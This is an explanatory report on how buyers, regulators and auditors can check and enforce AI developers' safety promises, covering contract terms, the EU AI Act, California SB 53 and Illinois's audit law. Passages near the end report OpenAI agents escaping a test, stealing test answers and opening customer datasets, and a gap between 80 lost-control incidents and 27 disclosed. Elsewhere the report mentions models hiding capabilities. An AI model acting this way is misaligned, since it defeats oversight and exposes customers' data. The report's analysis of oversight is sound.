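The March draft didn't define "major" or "minor", so a supplier could halve the buyer's time by calling a new model version 5.1 instead of 6. It also gave the buyer no right to keep the old model if the new one failed. The hospital's contract can fix both problems: "Any new model file is a major version. If it fails the customer's test, the developer keeps the old version available for up to 90 more days."

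Contractors must also give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers worse. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects found. But a contractor that doesn't test a change may never identify the harm. Suppose a developer loosens a filter on March 2, tests the result on March 30 and notifies the hospital on April 6. It has met the deadline, but the nurses have used the weaker filter for five weeks. If the change raised the rate of dangerous answers from 0.5% to 1%, a hospital that sends 1,000 questions a month would have received about six extra dangerous answers, which testing before the change would have avoided.

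GSA's June draft went further, requiring 30 days' notice of any planned material change and immediate notice of emergency changes (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Suppliers raised two objections.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) says that many contractors resell someone else's model and often don't know about a change unless the developer publishes release notes. The final clause makes an exception for a model that a third party retires. Zava reports that the contractor then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the new model once it is available.

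The buyer's remaining time therefore depends on how much notice the developer gives. On September 30, Anthropic announced that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave customers 61 days. A contractor that took the full five business days to pass on the notice would have left its buyer 54 days. If the developer had given 15 days' notice, the buyer could have had only eight. Zava suggests asking to see the developer's original notice, which would show whether the contractor caused any delay.

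The other objection was that buyers would receive too many notices. The June draft defined a material change as one that "could affect" the system's trustworthiness, security or operation. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) argued that this might cover hundreds or thousands of changes a day, and that officials couldn't pick out the important ones. It proposed covering only changes "likely to affect" those qualities, weighted by risk. That would produce fewer notices but let the supplier judge which changes qualify. The hospital could instead have the developer log every change and send notices only for those the contract lists.

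GSA also has protections that don't depend on notice. It can run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for those tests. It can also suspend use of the model at any time. A hospital could ask for the same rights, but its tests wouldn't reveal incidents elsewhere.

### When no notice arrives

A hospital that hears nothing for ten months can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer kept quiet. Adding more duties to notify doesn't solve this, because the developer could ignore those too without the hospital knowing.

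A better solution is to require a report, often called a nil report, even when nothing has happened. The head of safety's quarterly certificate could serve as one if it were monthly: "By the fifth business day of each month, the developer's head of safety signs a statement that lists every notifiable change, failed test and serious incident in the previous month, or confirms that there were none." If the statement doesn't arrive, every customer can see that the developer broke its promise.

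Customers can also check the statements against their own records. If the 200 hospitals together reported 12 serious incidents in March and the statement lists seven, they know it is incomplete. But they can't detect the omission of an incident that happened inside the developer's offices.

The person who signs may also be honest but badly informed. If the statement covers only what the signer knows, the signer is safest not asking about incidents. The contract should therefore require the signer to list the records searched and the teams consulted, and require the developer to monitor for incidents. A monthly statement could still arrive more than a month after an incident, so it can't replace the 72-hour notice.

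State law already requires something similar. Large developers in California and New York must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a duty in Illinois to submit such summaries regularly. But under the wording "any assessment", a developer that made none may have nothing to send. California also keeps the summaries confidential, so customers can't see whether a developer filed one. The states could fix this without revealing secrets by requiring developers to report even when they made no assessment, and by publishing a list of the companies that filed.

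A public version log lets customers check for changes between statements. Each entry would give the date, the hash of the model file, the settings changed and the hash of the previous entry. A customer that saved the latest hash could then detect any later rewriting of the log. The log can't reveal a change that the developer never entered, but if the service attests to a file that isn't in the log, the hospital has proof of a missing notice. Without attestations, the hospital can only compare samples of answers.

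Developers' own staff can reveal omissions that leave no trace outside the company. Illinois's law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. If five employees knew about a hidden incident and each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 41%. But a threat from one manager could keep all five from reporting, and a report to the company or the state might never reach the hospital. The contract can also let staff tell the evaluator about a missing notice, bar the developer from punishing them for it, and require the evaluator to alert customers once it has confirmed the omission.

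## How regulators have compliance checked

The hospital can negotiate for an evaluator who will tell it when a notice is missing. Its patients have no contract with the developer, so they depend on the state to have somebody check the tests. Legislators must decide who writes the requirements and who checks that developers meet them. The EU writes its own requirements for high-risk products but lets many makers check their own compliance. California and Illinois let developers write most of their own promises, and from 2028 Illinois will require developers to hire an outsider to check that they keep them.

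### From requirement to CE mark

Suppose the developer also sells the hospital an emergency triage system, which counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Once the rules for such systems apply, the developer has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it:

1. The developer designs the system to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
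2. It writes technical documentation, which includes its test methods, its measures of accuracy, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed.
3. It can apply harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A system that follows one has a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.
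4. The developer or a notified body assesses the system and the developer's quality management, meaning its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping.
5. The developer signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for uses such as triage, registers the system in an EU database.
6. It monitors the system in use and repeats the assessment after a substantial modification.

If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark, so the hospital can see whether an outsider was involved. The hospital has no right to the test reports, but the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, and the hospital can compare that figure with its own records. If the stated accuracy is 95% for urgent patients, and the system recognized only 352 of the hospital's last 400 urgent patients (88%), chance is not a plausible explanation for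 the gap, but the hospital's patients may have been harder to sort than those in the test.

### Who may assess their own systems

The system's category determines whether an outsider examines it. The procedures in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 43*, and the dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
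|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education, emergency triage and policing | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

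The triage system could fall into two of these categories, because software that informs treatment is often a medical device. If it is one, the developer must follow the procedure for medical devices, under which a notified body generally assesses such software. If it is not, the developer assesses it alone. The tool that drafts the nurses' replies may not be high-risk, since drafting messages is not a listed use.

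The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* reproduces the procedure for self-assessment, which the EU AI Act calls internal control. The developer checks its own quality management, compares its documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. No one outside the company has to read the documentation or the results of these checks before the system is sold.

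A notified body can demand further tests and, if the developer's tests don't satisfy it, run its own. It can also make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters, if everything else has failed to settle whether the system complies. Few counterparties could get such a right by contract.

The European Union's legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, because standards, guidance and national authorities were all running late. A draft standard on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025, and a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the EU cites it in its Official Journal. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so without a standard, a developer that assesses its own triage system also decides what "appropriate" means.

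Systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer that launched its triage system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private hospitals without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they have changed.

### Changes after the assessment

A substantial modification is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes the developer documented in advance don't count. The exception is sensible, but an outsider can't tell how broadly the developer described those changes. The hospital's own list of material changes is easier to check.

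A customer can also take on the developer's duties by accident. If the hospital began using its drafting tool to decide which patients to see first, the hospital could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to show that the system complies, even though it has no access to the model.

The 2026 amendments require the original developer to give the new provider technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that may want to adapt a product should check for such a restriction before signing a contract.

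When a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model, the two must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. This gives the builder a legal reason to insist on terms for testing, even when the model developer is much larger.

### Checks after the sale

Market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that enforce product rules, can demand a developer's documentation at any time and, in some cases, its source code. If the developer assessed its own system, this may be the first time an outsider looks at the tests.

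The amendments give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Medical devices and several other categories stay with national authorities. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, appoint independent experts, and order the company to provide access to its system and explain it. If a system the AI Office oversees needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns a notified body to do it on its behalf. The developer still pays the fee but no longer chooses who examines the system.

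The AI Office can also make a developer's voluntary commitment legally binding. For example, a developer under investigation because its tests looked inadequate might offer to have an outsider repeat them every six months. If the AI Office makes that commitment binding, it must publish the main content of its decision, so customers could read a commitment that a regulator had accepted as adequate. The AI Office can reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitment or supplied misleading information.

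### General-purpose models

The general-purpose model inside a triage system needs no conformity assessment or CE mark of its own. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

The Code of Practice requires developers that have signed it to run state-of-the-art tests before release, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. The testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against the model hiding what it can do. The developer then sends the AI Office a report on the model.

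Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The developer can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

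A commitment to outside testing with specific exceptions is much better than a commitment to outside testing "as appropriate", because the developer has to justify using an exception in its report to the AI Office. A public call for outside testers also leaves a record that anyone can check. A claim that a new model is as safe as an old one is harder to verify, since the developer makes that comparison itself. The report normally stays between the developer and the AI Office, so a customer may never learn that the developer used an exception.

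Signing the Code gives a developer no presumption of conformity, as the 2026 amendments confirm.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they don't settle whether a developer has complied, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for the source code or for access through an interface, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Office can therefore get the model access that other counterparties lack, but it doesn't have to test every model before release.

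### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must write, follow and publish a framework, the law's term for a frontier safety policy. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, secures its models and uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part.

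Anyone can check that the framework and the summary exist and compare them. If a developer promises in its framework to have an outside cyber test before every release and the summary mentions none, that is a possible breach. But if the summary mentions a test, a reader can't tell whether it took place as described. California bans materially false statements about compliance, which gives developers a reason to be truthful, but the ban doesn't require anyone to check for them.

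Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of Illinois's mandatory audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Advocates had pushed for one in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

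The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

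The auditor checks whether the developer has published the documents the law requires, followed its own framework and made no materially false statements about its safety work. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. An audit would therefore not reveal whether the developer had kept its promise to the hospital to test for wrong drug doses.

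The developer has to give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to run tests. An auditor could argue that checking a reported score requires access to the model, and the developer could reply that the logs are enough.

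The auditor's signed report has to cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and advice on how to comply better
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed
- the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest

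The developer must publish the report, with any redactions, and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving it. But the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029.

The developer can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe each redaction and give the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. Unlike the hospital's draft contract, the law doesn't list any facts that the developer may never remove. State officials also receive a redacted copy, though one provision covers any cases where they have a full one.

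Almost any competent organization may act as auditor. It must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and it must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the law doesn't require a licence, auditor rotation or a cooling-off period, and it doesn't stop the developer from replacing an auditor after a bad report. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm such as Accenture would qualify.

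Federal proposals differ on who should carry out evaluations. The draft Great American AI Act would license independent verification organizations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Three later proposals, none of them law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators work without a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Licensing can keep out unqualified evaluators, but it could also reduce the already small number of evaluators available.

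### How much an audit can establish

An auditor who spends three weeks reading documents can't support the same conclusions as a team that has watched a company for years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell which kind of audit they are looking at.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it could establish | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
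| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of results, and a tested model that differs from the one in service | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
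| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

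Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but a $1 million audit would cost the smallest developer covered by Illinois's law about 0.2% of its yearly revenue, so cost alone is a weak argument against Level 2.

At Level 2, auditors would answer several of the hospital's questions by repeating a sample of the developer's own tests and checking that the model they examined was the one in service. But if the developer had skipped a required review in 10 of 200 decisions and the auditors examined 30 at random, they would have about a 19% chance of seeing none of the ten.

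An accurate audit can also mislead if it covers too little. A developer may have a well-controlled public product and a riskier model that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

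*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) divides the design of a review into six choices: who conducts it, what information they use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect the company's decisions, and when the review takes place. For each choice, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. A company can mix these levels, for example by letting several specialist teams inspect its systems but publishing only a short statement. A promise of "an independent compliance review" is therefore vague unless the developer specifies all six choices.

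Illinois's law requires an annual review and a published report, but it doesn't set an assurance level or make a model's release depend on the findings. One auditor could comply by reading policies and interviewing managers, and another by repeating tests.

### Checking promises that developers wrote themselves

The main objection to compliance audits is that they check a company's paperwork against promises the company wrote itself. Suppose one developer promises that an outside evaluator will test every new model for at least 20 business days, but the evaluator once gets only 12. Another promises outside tests "as appropriate" and arranges none. An Illinois auditor could report a material deviation by the more careful developer and find that the other had substantially complied. This would give developers a reason to make their promises vaguer.

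The objection applies to some regimes more than others, because they divide the writing and the checking differently.

| Regime | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | Must an outsider test the model? | What a customer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-assessment | The legislator | The developer | No | The declaration and the stated accuracy |
| EU notified body | The legislator | The notified body | Only if the developer's tests don't satisfy it | The same, with the body's number after the CE mark |
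| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's rules | The AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions | Published summaries in some cases |
| California | The developer, on listed topics | Nobody routinely | No | The framework and a summary for each new model |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer, on listed topics | An auditor the developer hires | No | The same kinds of documents and a redacted audit report |

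Checking a company against its own promises is still worthwhile when those promises are specific. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from relying on developers' own accounts to independent verification. An auditor who reads the internal records can discover that a promised test never took place, which no reader of a California framework could do. But an audit adds little when a promise is so vague that the developer can hardly break it.

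Publishing frameworks could make them less vague, because customers and legislators can compare them and press developers for firmer ones. Illinois's auditors may not help with this, since the law calls for recommendations on how the developer can better comply with its duties, not on whether its thresholds are strict enough.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures and judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. That would catch a developer with weak promises, but only if auditors could agree on what good practice is. The EU's experience suggests that reaching agreement will be slow. Although its legislators wrote the requirements themselves, developers were still waiting for the standards two years after the AI Act became law.

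For now, a legislature could require auditors to report a few specific facts about each new model without deciding how safe a model must be. The auditor would report which promised tests were run, when, on which model file, and whether the results met the developer's own threshold. If a developer had made only vague promises, the report would list noticeably few tests.

Audits can also become a formality if nobody checks the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US. Illinois has no such body, so readers will have to judge each audit largely by the auditor's account of its methods. If that account lists only policies and interviews, readers should assume that nobody repeated a test.

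## Who can enforce a commitment, and with what proof

An auditor can report that a developer skipped a promised test, but somebody else has to impose a consequence. Who can do that depends on where the developer made the promise.

| Where the promise appears | Who may act | What they have to prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supply contract | The customer | The developer broke a term | Compensation, a refund or an end to the contract |
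| A safety policy and nowhere else | Nobody | Nothing, because there is no claim to bring | Nothing |
| A safety policy covered by California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | The developer broke its own framework or made a materially false or misleading statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Advertising and other public claims | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | The claim was likely to mislead people | Court orders and, under many state laws, a penalty for each violation |
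| A prospectus | Investors who bought the shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A statement that mattered to investors was false or misleading | The investors' losses, or penalties |
| An EU conformity assessment | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The system breaks a legal requirement | Correction, withdrawal and fines |
| The EU's rules for general-purpose models | The AI Office | The developer broke the rules | Restriction, withdrawal, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

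The hospital can usually sue only under its contract. For most other breaches, it can complain to the responsible authority, which may not act. Its patients are in a weaker position, since a court will usually let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that person the right. Nobody can sue over the White House accord, which is only "morally binding".

### How a published policy becomes binding

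A statute can turn a company's own policy into a legal duty, as SB 53 does in California. The penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), makes a developer's failure to follow its own framework a violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

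A developer can still amend its framework, and because it has 30 days to publish the change, a breach can be hard to prove. Suppose it drops a promised cyber test on February 27, releases an untested model on March 1 and publishes the amendment on March 29. For four weeks, the release would look like a breach, and the developer's defense would depend on proving that it made the change before the release.

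SB 53 also excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The exception covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misread its framework and skipped a test could still owe a penalty for not complying. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in applying the law. That choice will affect how many promises the attorney general can enforce.

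SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, so a promise about drug doses falls outside it. State laws against deceptive trade practices cover claims about almost any product. But they penalize misleading claims, not missing tests, and a developer that openly admits it never tested a model hasn't deceived anyone about its testing. These laws also work best against statements of fact, such as "Our medical model passed a 3,000-question test in January." A statement like "we are committed to safety" is too vague to disprove.

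A company that sells shares to the public has to describe itself accurately to investors too. Under US law, investors can recover losses if the registration statement for the shares contained a material falsehood, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's November disclosure that it had met its own threshold appeared in a registration statement.

However, much of what developers write about risk is opinion. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. Investors sue over losses on their shares, so they have no claim if a skipped test never comes to light.

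The hospital's surest option is to write the promise into its contract. Many standard contracts state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which can exclude anything on the developer's website. The hospital can avoid this by attaching the named version of the policy and adding, "The attached policy is part of this contract."

### A hallucination rate in Texas

In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, used deception law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company much like the hospital's supplier. It sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software.

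Pieces, a healthcare AI firm, had advertised rates of less than one in 100,000 for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement imposed none.

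Texas gave up its claims over Pieces' metrics in return for promises about future conduct. Holland & Knight (2024) dates the court filing to late August. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must either clearly disclose the metric's definition and method of calculation or have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. State AG Report adds that Pieces must disclose known risks of error and may not misrepresent its products' accuracy.

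These duties last five years, though the state can end them after one. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court decided who was right, and the duties set no maximum error rate.

The duty to define metrics is useful because the same error rate can mean very different risks depending on what it counts. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If its rate counted severe errors per summary, there should have been at most about 54 of them. If it counted them per sentence, and a typical summary had 50 sentences, there could have been 2,700. A hospital that didn't know which definition Pieces used could be wrong about the risk by a factor of 50.

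Even with a clear definition, a hospital would find it hard to check such a low rate. It would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 100,000. Even if the true rate were 100 times higher, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would have a 37% chance of finding no severe errors.

The Federal Trade Commission had an easier claim to check in 2025, when it acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general text. A hundred samples are enough to tell those two figures apart. In the settlement, Workado agreed to make such claims only with reliable evidence and to keep that evidence. A promised error rate of 1% may therefore be more useful to a customer than one of 0.001%, if the customer can measure only the first.

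### Two disputes over OpenAI's promises

The first public complaint that a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cyber risk.

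The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in its safety report on the model. OpenAI's indirect tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

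Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified its rules before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the company wrote the rule, applied it and then explained what it meant, without a decision by any outside party. A contract can guard against this by stating, "If a safety requirement has two reasonable readings, the stricter one applies until the developer publishes a correction." The developer would then have a reason to find ambiguities before a release.

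The second dispute followed the Hugging Face attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, but the agents had stolen test answers and opened five customer datasets. The legislature had narrowed some of these categories to events that actually cause harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

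California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway and demanded records from OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

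Much of the complaint is about OpenAI's promises about testing. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran in secure environments with constant oversight, while it failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference doesn't prove deception unless OpenAI led people to believe it had disclosed every incident.

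OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's allegations remain unproven.

The case also shows that a subpoena may produce little. The complaint alleges that almost seven weeks after receiving one, OpenAI had handed over only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders. If the attorney general of the company's home state has trouble getting test records, a hospital should not count on getting them after a dispute begins.

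Other states have also relied on deception law. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office presents its claims under the state's deceptive practices act as a matter of public interest. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint contrasts OpenAI's public messages about safety with what happened to users. Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, partly over dangerous medical advice. These suits concern harm to users more than skipped tests, but they could establish how courts treat a developer's general claims about safety.

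### How companies kept earlier promises

Before such laws existed, outsiders could score companies on their commitments but not enforce them. In the 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023. They turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

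The method can't distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that kept it without saying so publicly. This matters most for security, where a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses. The scores are much stronger evidence of what companies disclose than of whether they kept their promises. The Belfer Center found more recently that companies gave no specific public response to 86% of significant outside findings, which suggests that the lack of disclosure has continued.

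### Terms that make a breach easier to prove

The hospital can't change who has the test records, but it can change what happens if the developer fails to produce them.

The first step is to require the developer to keep its test logs. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule, but it covers only what developers redact from published documents, not every test log. The hospital's contract could read: "The developer keeps the complete log of every test for five years and gives it to the evaluator within ten business days of a request." Five years is longer than California's usual four-year deadline for suing over a written contract.

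A duty to keep logs also makes a missing log stronger evidence that a developer skipped the test. Suppose one developer in ten skips the test, and 90% of those that skip it can't produce a convincing log. Without the duty, if half of the honest developers delete their logs, there is only a 17% chance that a developer with a missing log skipped the test. If the duty reduces the share of honest developers with missing logs to 2%, that chance rises to 83%.

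Courts can draw a similar conclusion, called an adverse inference, when a party loses or destroys evidence. In an August letter, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records on cyber evaluations, including the safety procedures for running them, and warned of court sanctions if it did not (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). But US federal courts allow the strongest inferences from lost electronic records only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. Intent is hard to prove, so the contract should state the consequence of a missing record: "A test without a complete log counts as failed, whatever the reason for the loss."

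The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop certain cyber evaluations until it could show that it ran them safely. Officials could therefore demand that a developer stop a test it had promised a customer it would run. The contract can excuse the delay but still bar the developer from releasing the untested model to the customer.

New EU rules on product liability help injured people in a similar way. They apply to products, including software, that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If a company doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. An injured patient could benefit from this rule, but the hospital would still need its own clause for a claim under the contract.

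Shifting the burden of proof goes further than an inference, because the developer has to prove its case even when no record is missing. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how much this could matter. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. That would help OpenAI if the state had to prove that the model was autonomous, but count against it if OpenAI had to prove that the model was not. The hospital's clause could be: "In any dispute, the developer must show that it ran the specified test on the model in service."

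Developers could reasonably refuse to accept that burden for everything, since proving that a model is safe is much harder than proving that a test took place. The hospital can limit the clause to facts that a well-kept log would prove.

Other disputes need expertise more than evidence. A judge is poorly placed to decide, for example, whether six answers were dangerous. At signing, the parties can name a clinical pharmacist and a substitute, and include a clause such as: "The expert decides within 15 business days whether each disputed answer was dangerous. The decision binds both parties unless the expert acted dishonestly or made an obvious error." The expert should decide only that question, because a pharmacist has no special knowledge of whether the developer gave proper notice.

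The hospital also has to prove what a breach cost it. If proving a loss of $30,000 costs $200,000 in legal fees, the hospital won't sue, and the developer knows that. Agreed damages, a sum the parties fix in advance, solve this problem. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because US courts usually refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment.

In the hospital's case, the estimate could be the cost of having pharmacists check every reply while an untested model is in service. At 1,000 replies a month, two minutes per reply and $75 an hour, that comes to $2,500 a month. The contract should also exclude this sum from any general limit on the developer's liability.

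The hospital can avoid having to sue by holding back part of each year's fee until the evaluator's signed report arrives. If the developer thinks it has met the condition, it then has to bring a claim for the money. This helps small customers most, because they may have a good case but no money for a lawsuit.

A breach can be easier to prove if staff are free to report it. Under SB 53, employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. PolicyRisk adds that courts can shift the burden of proof to the employer in such cases.

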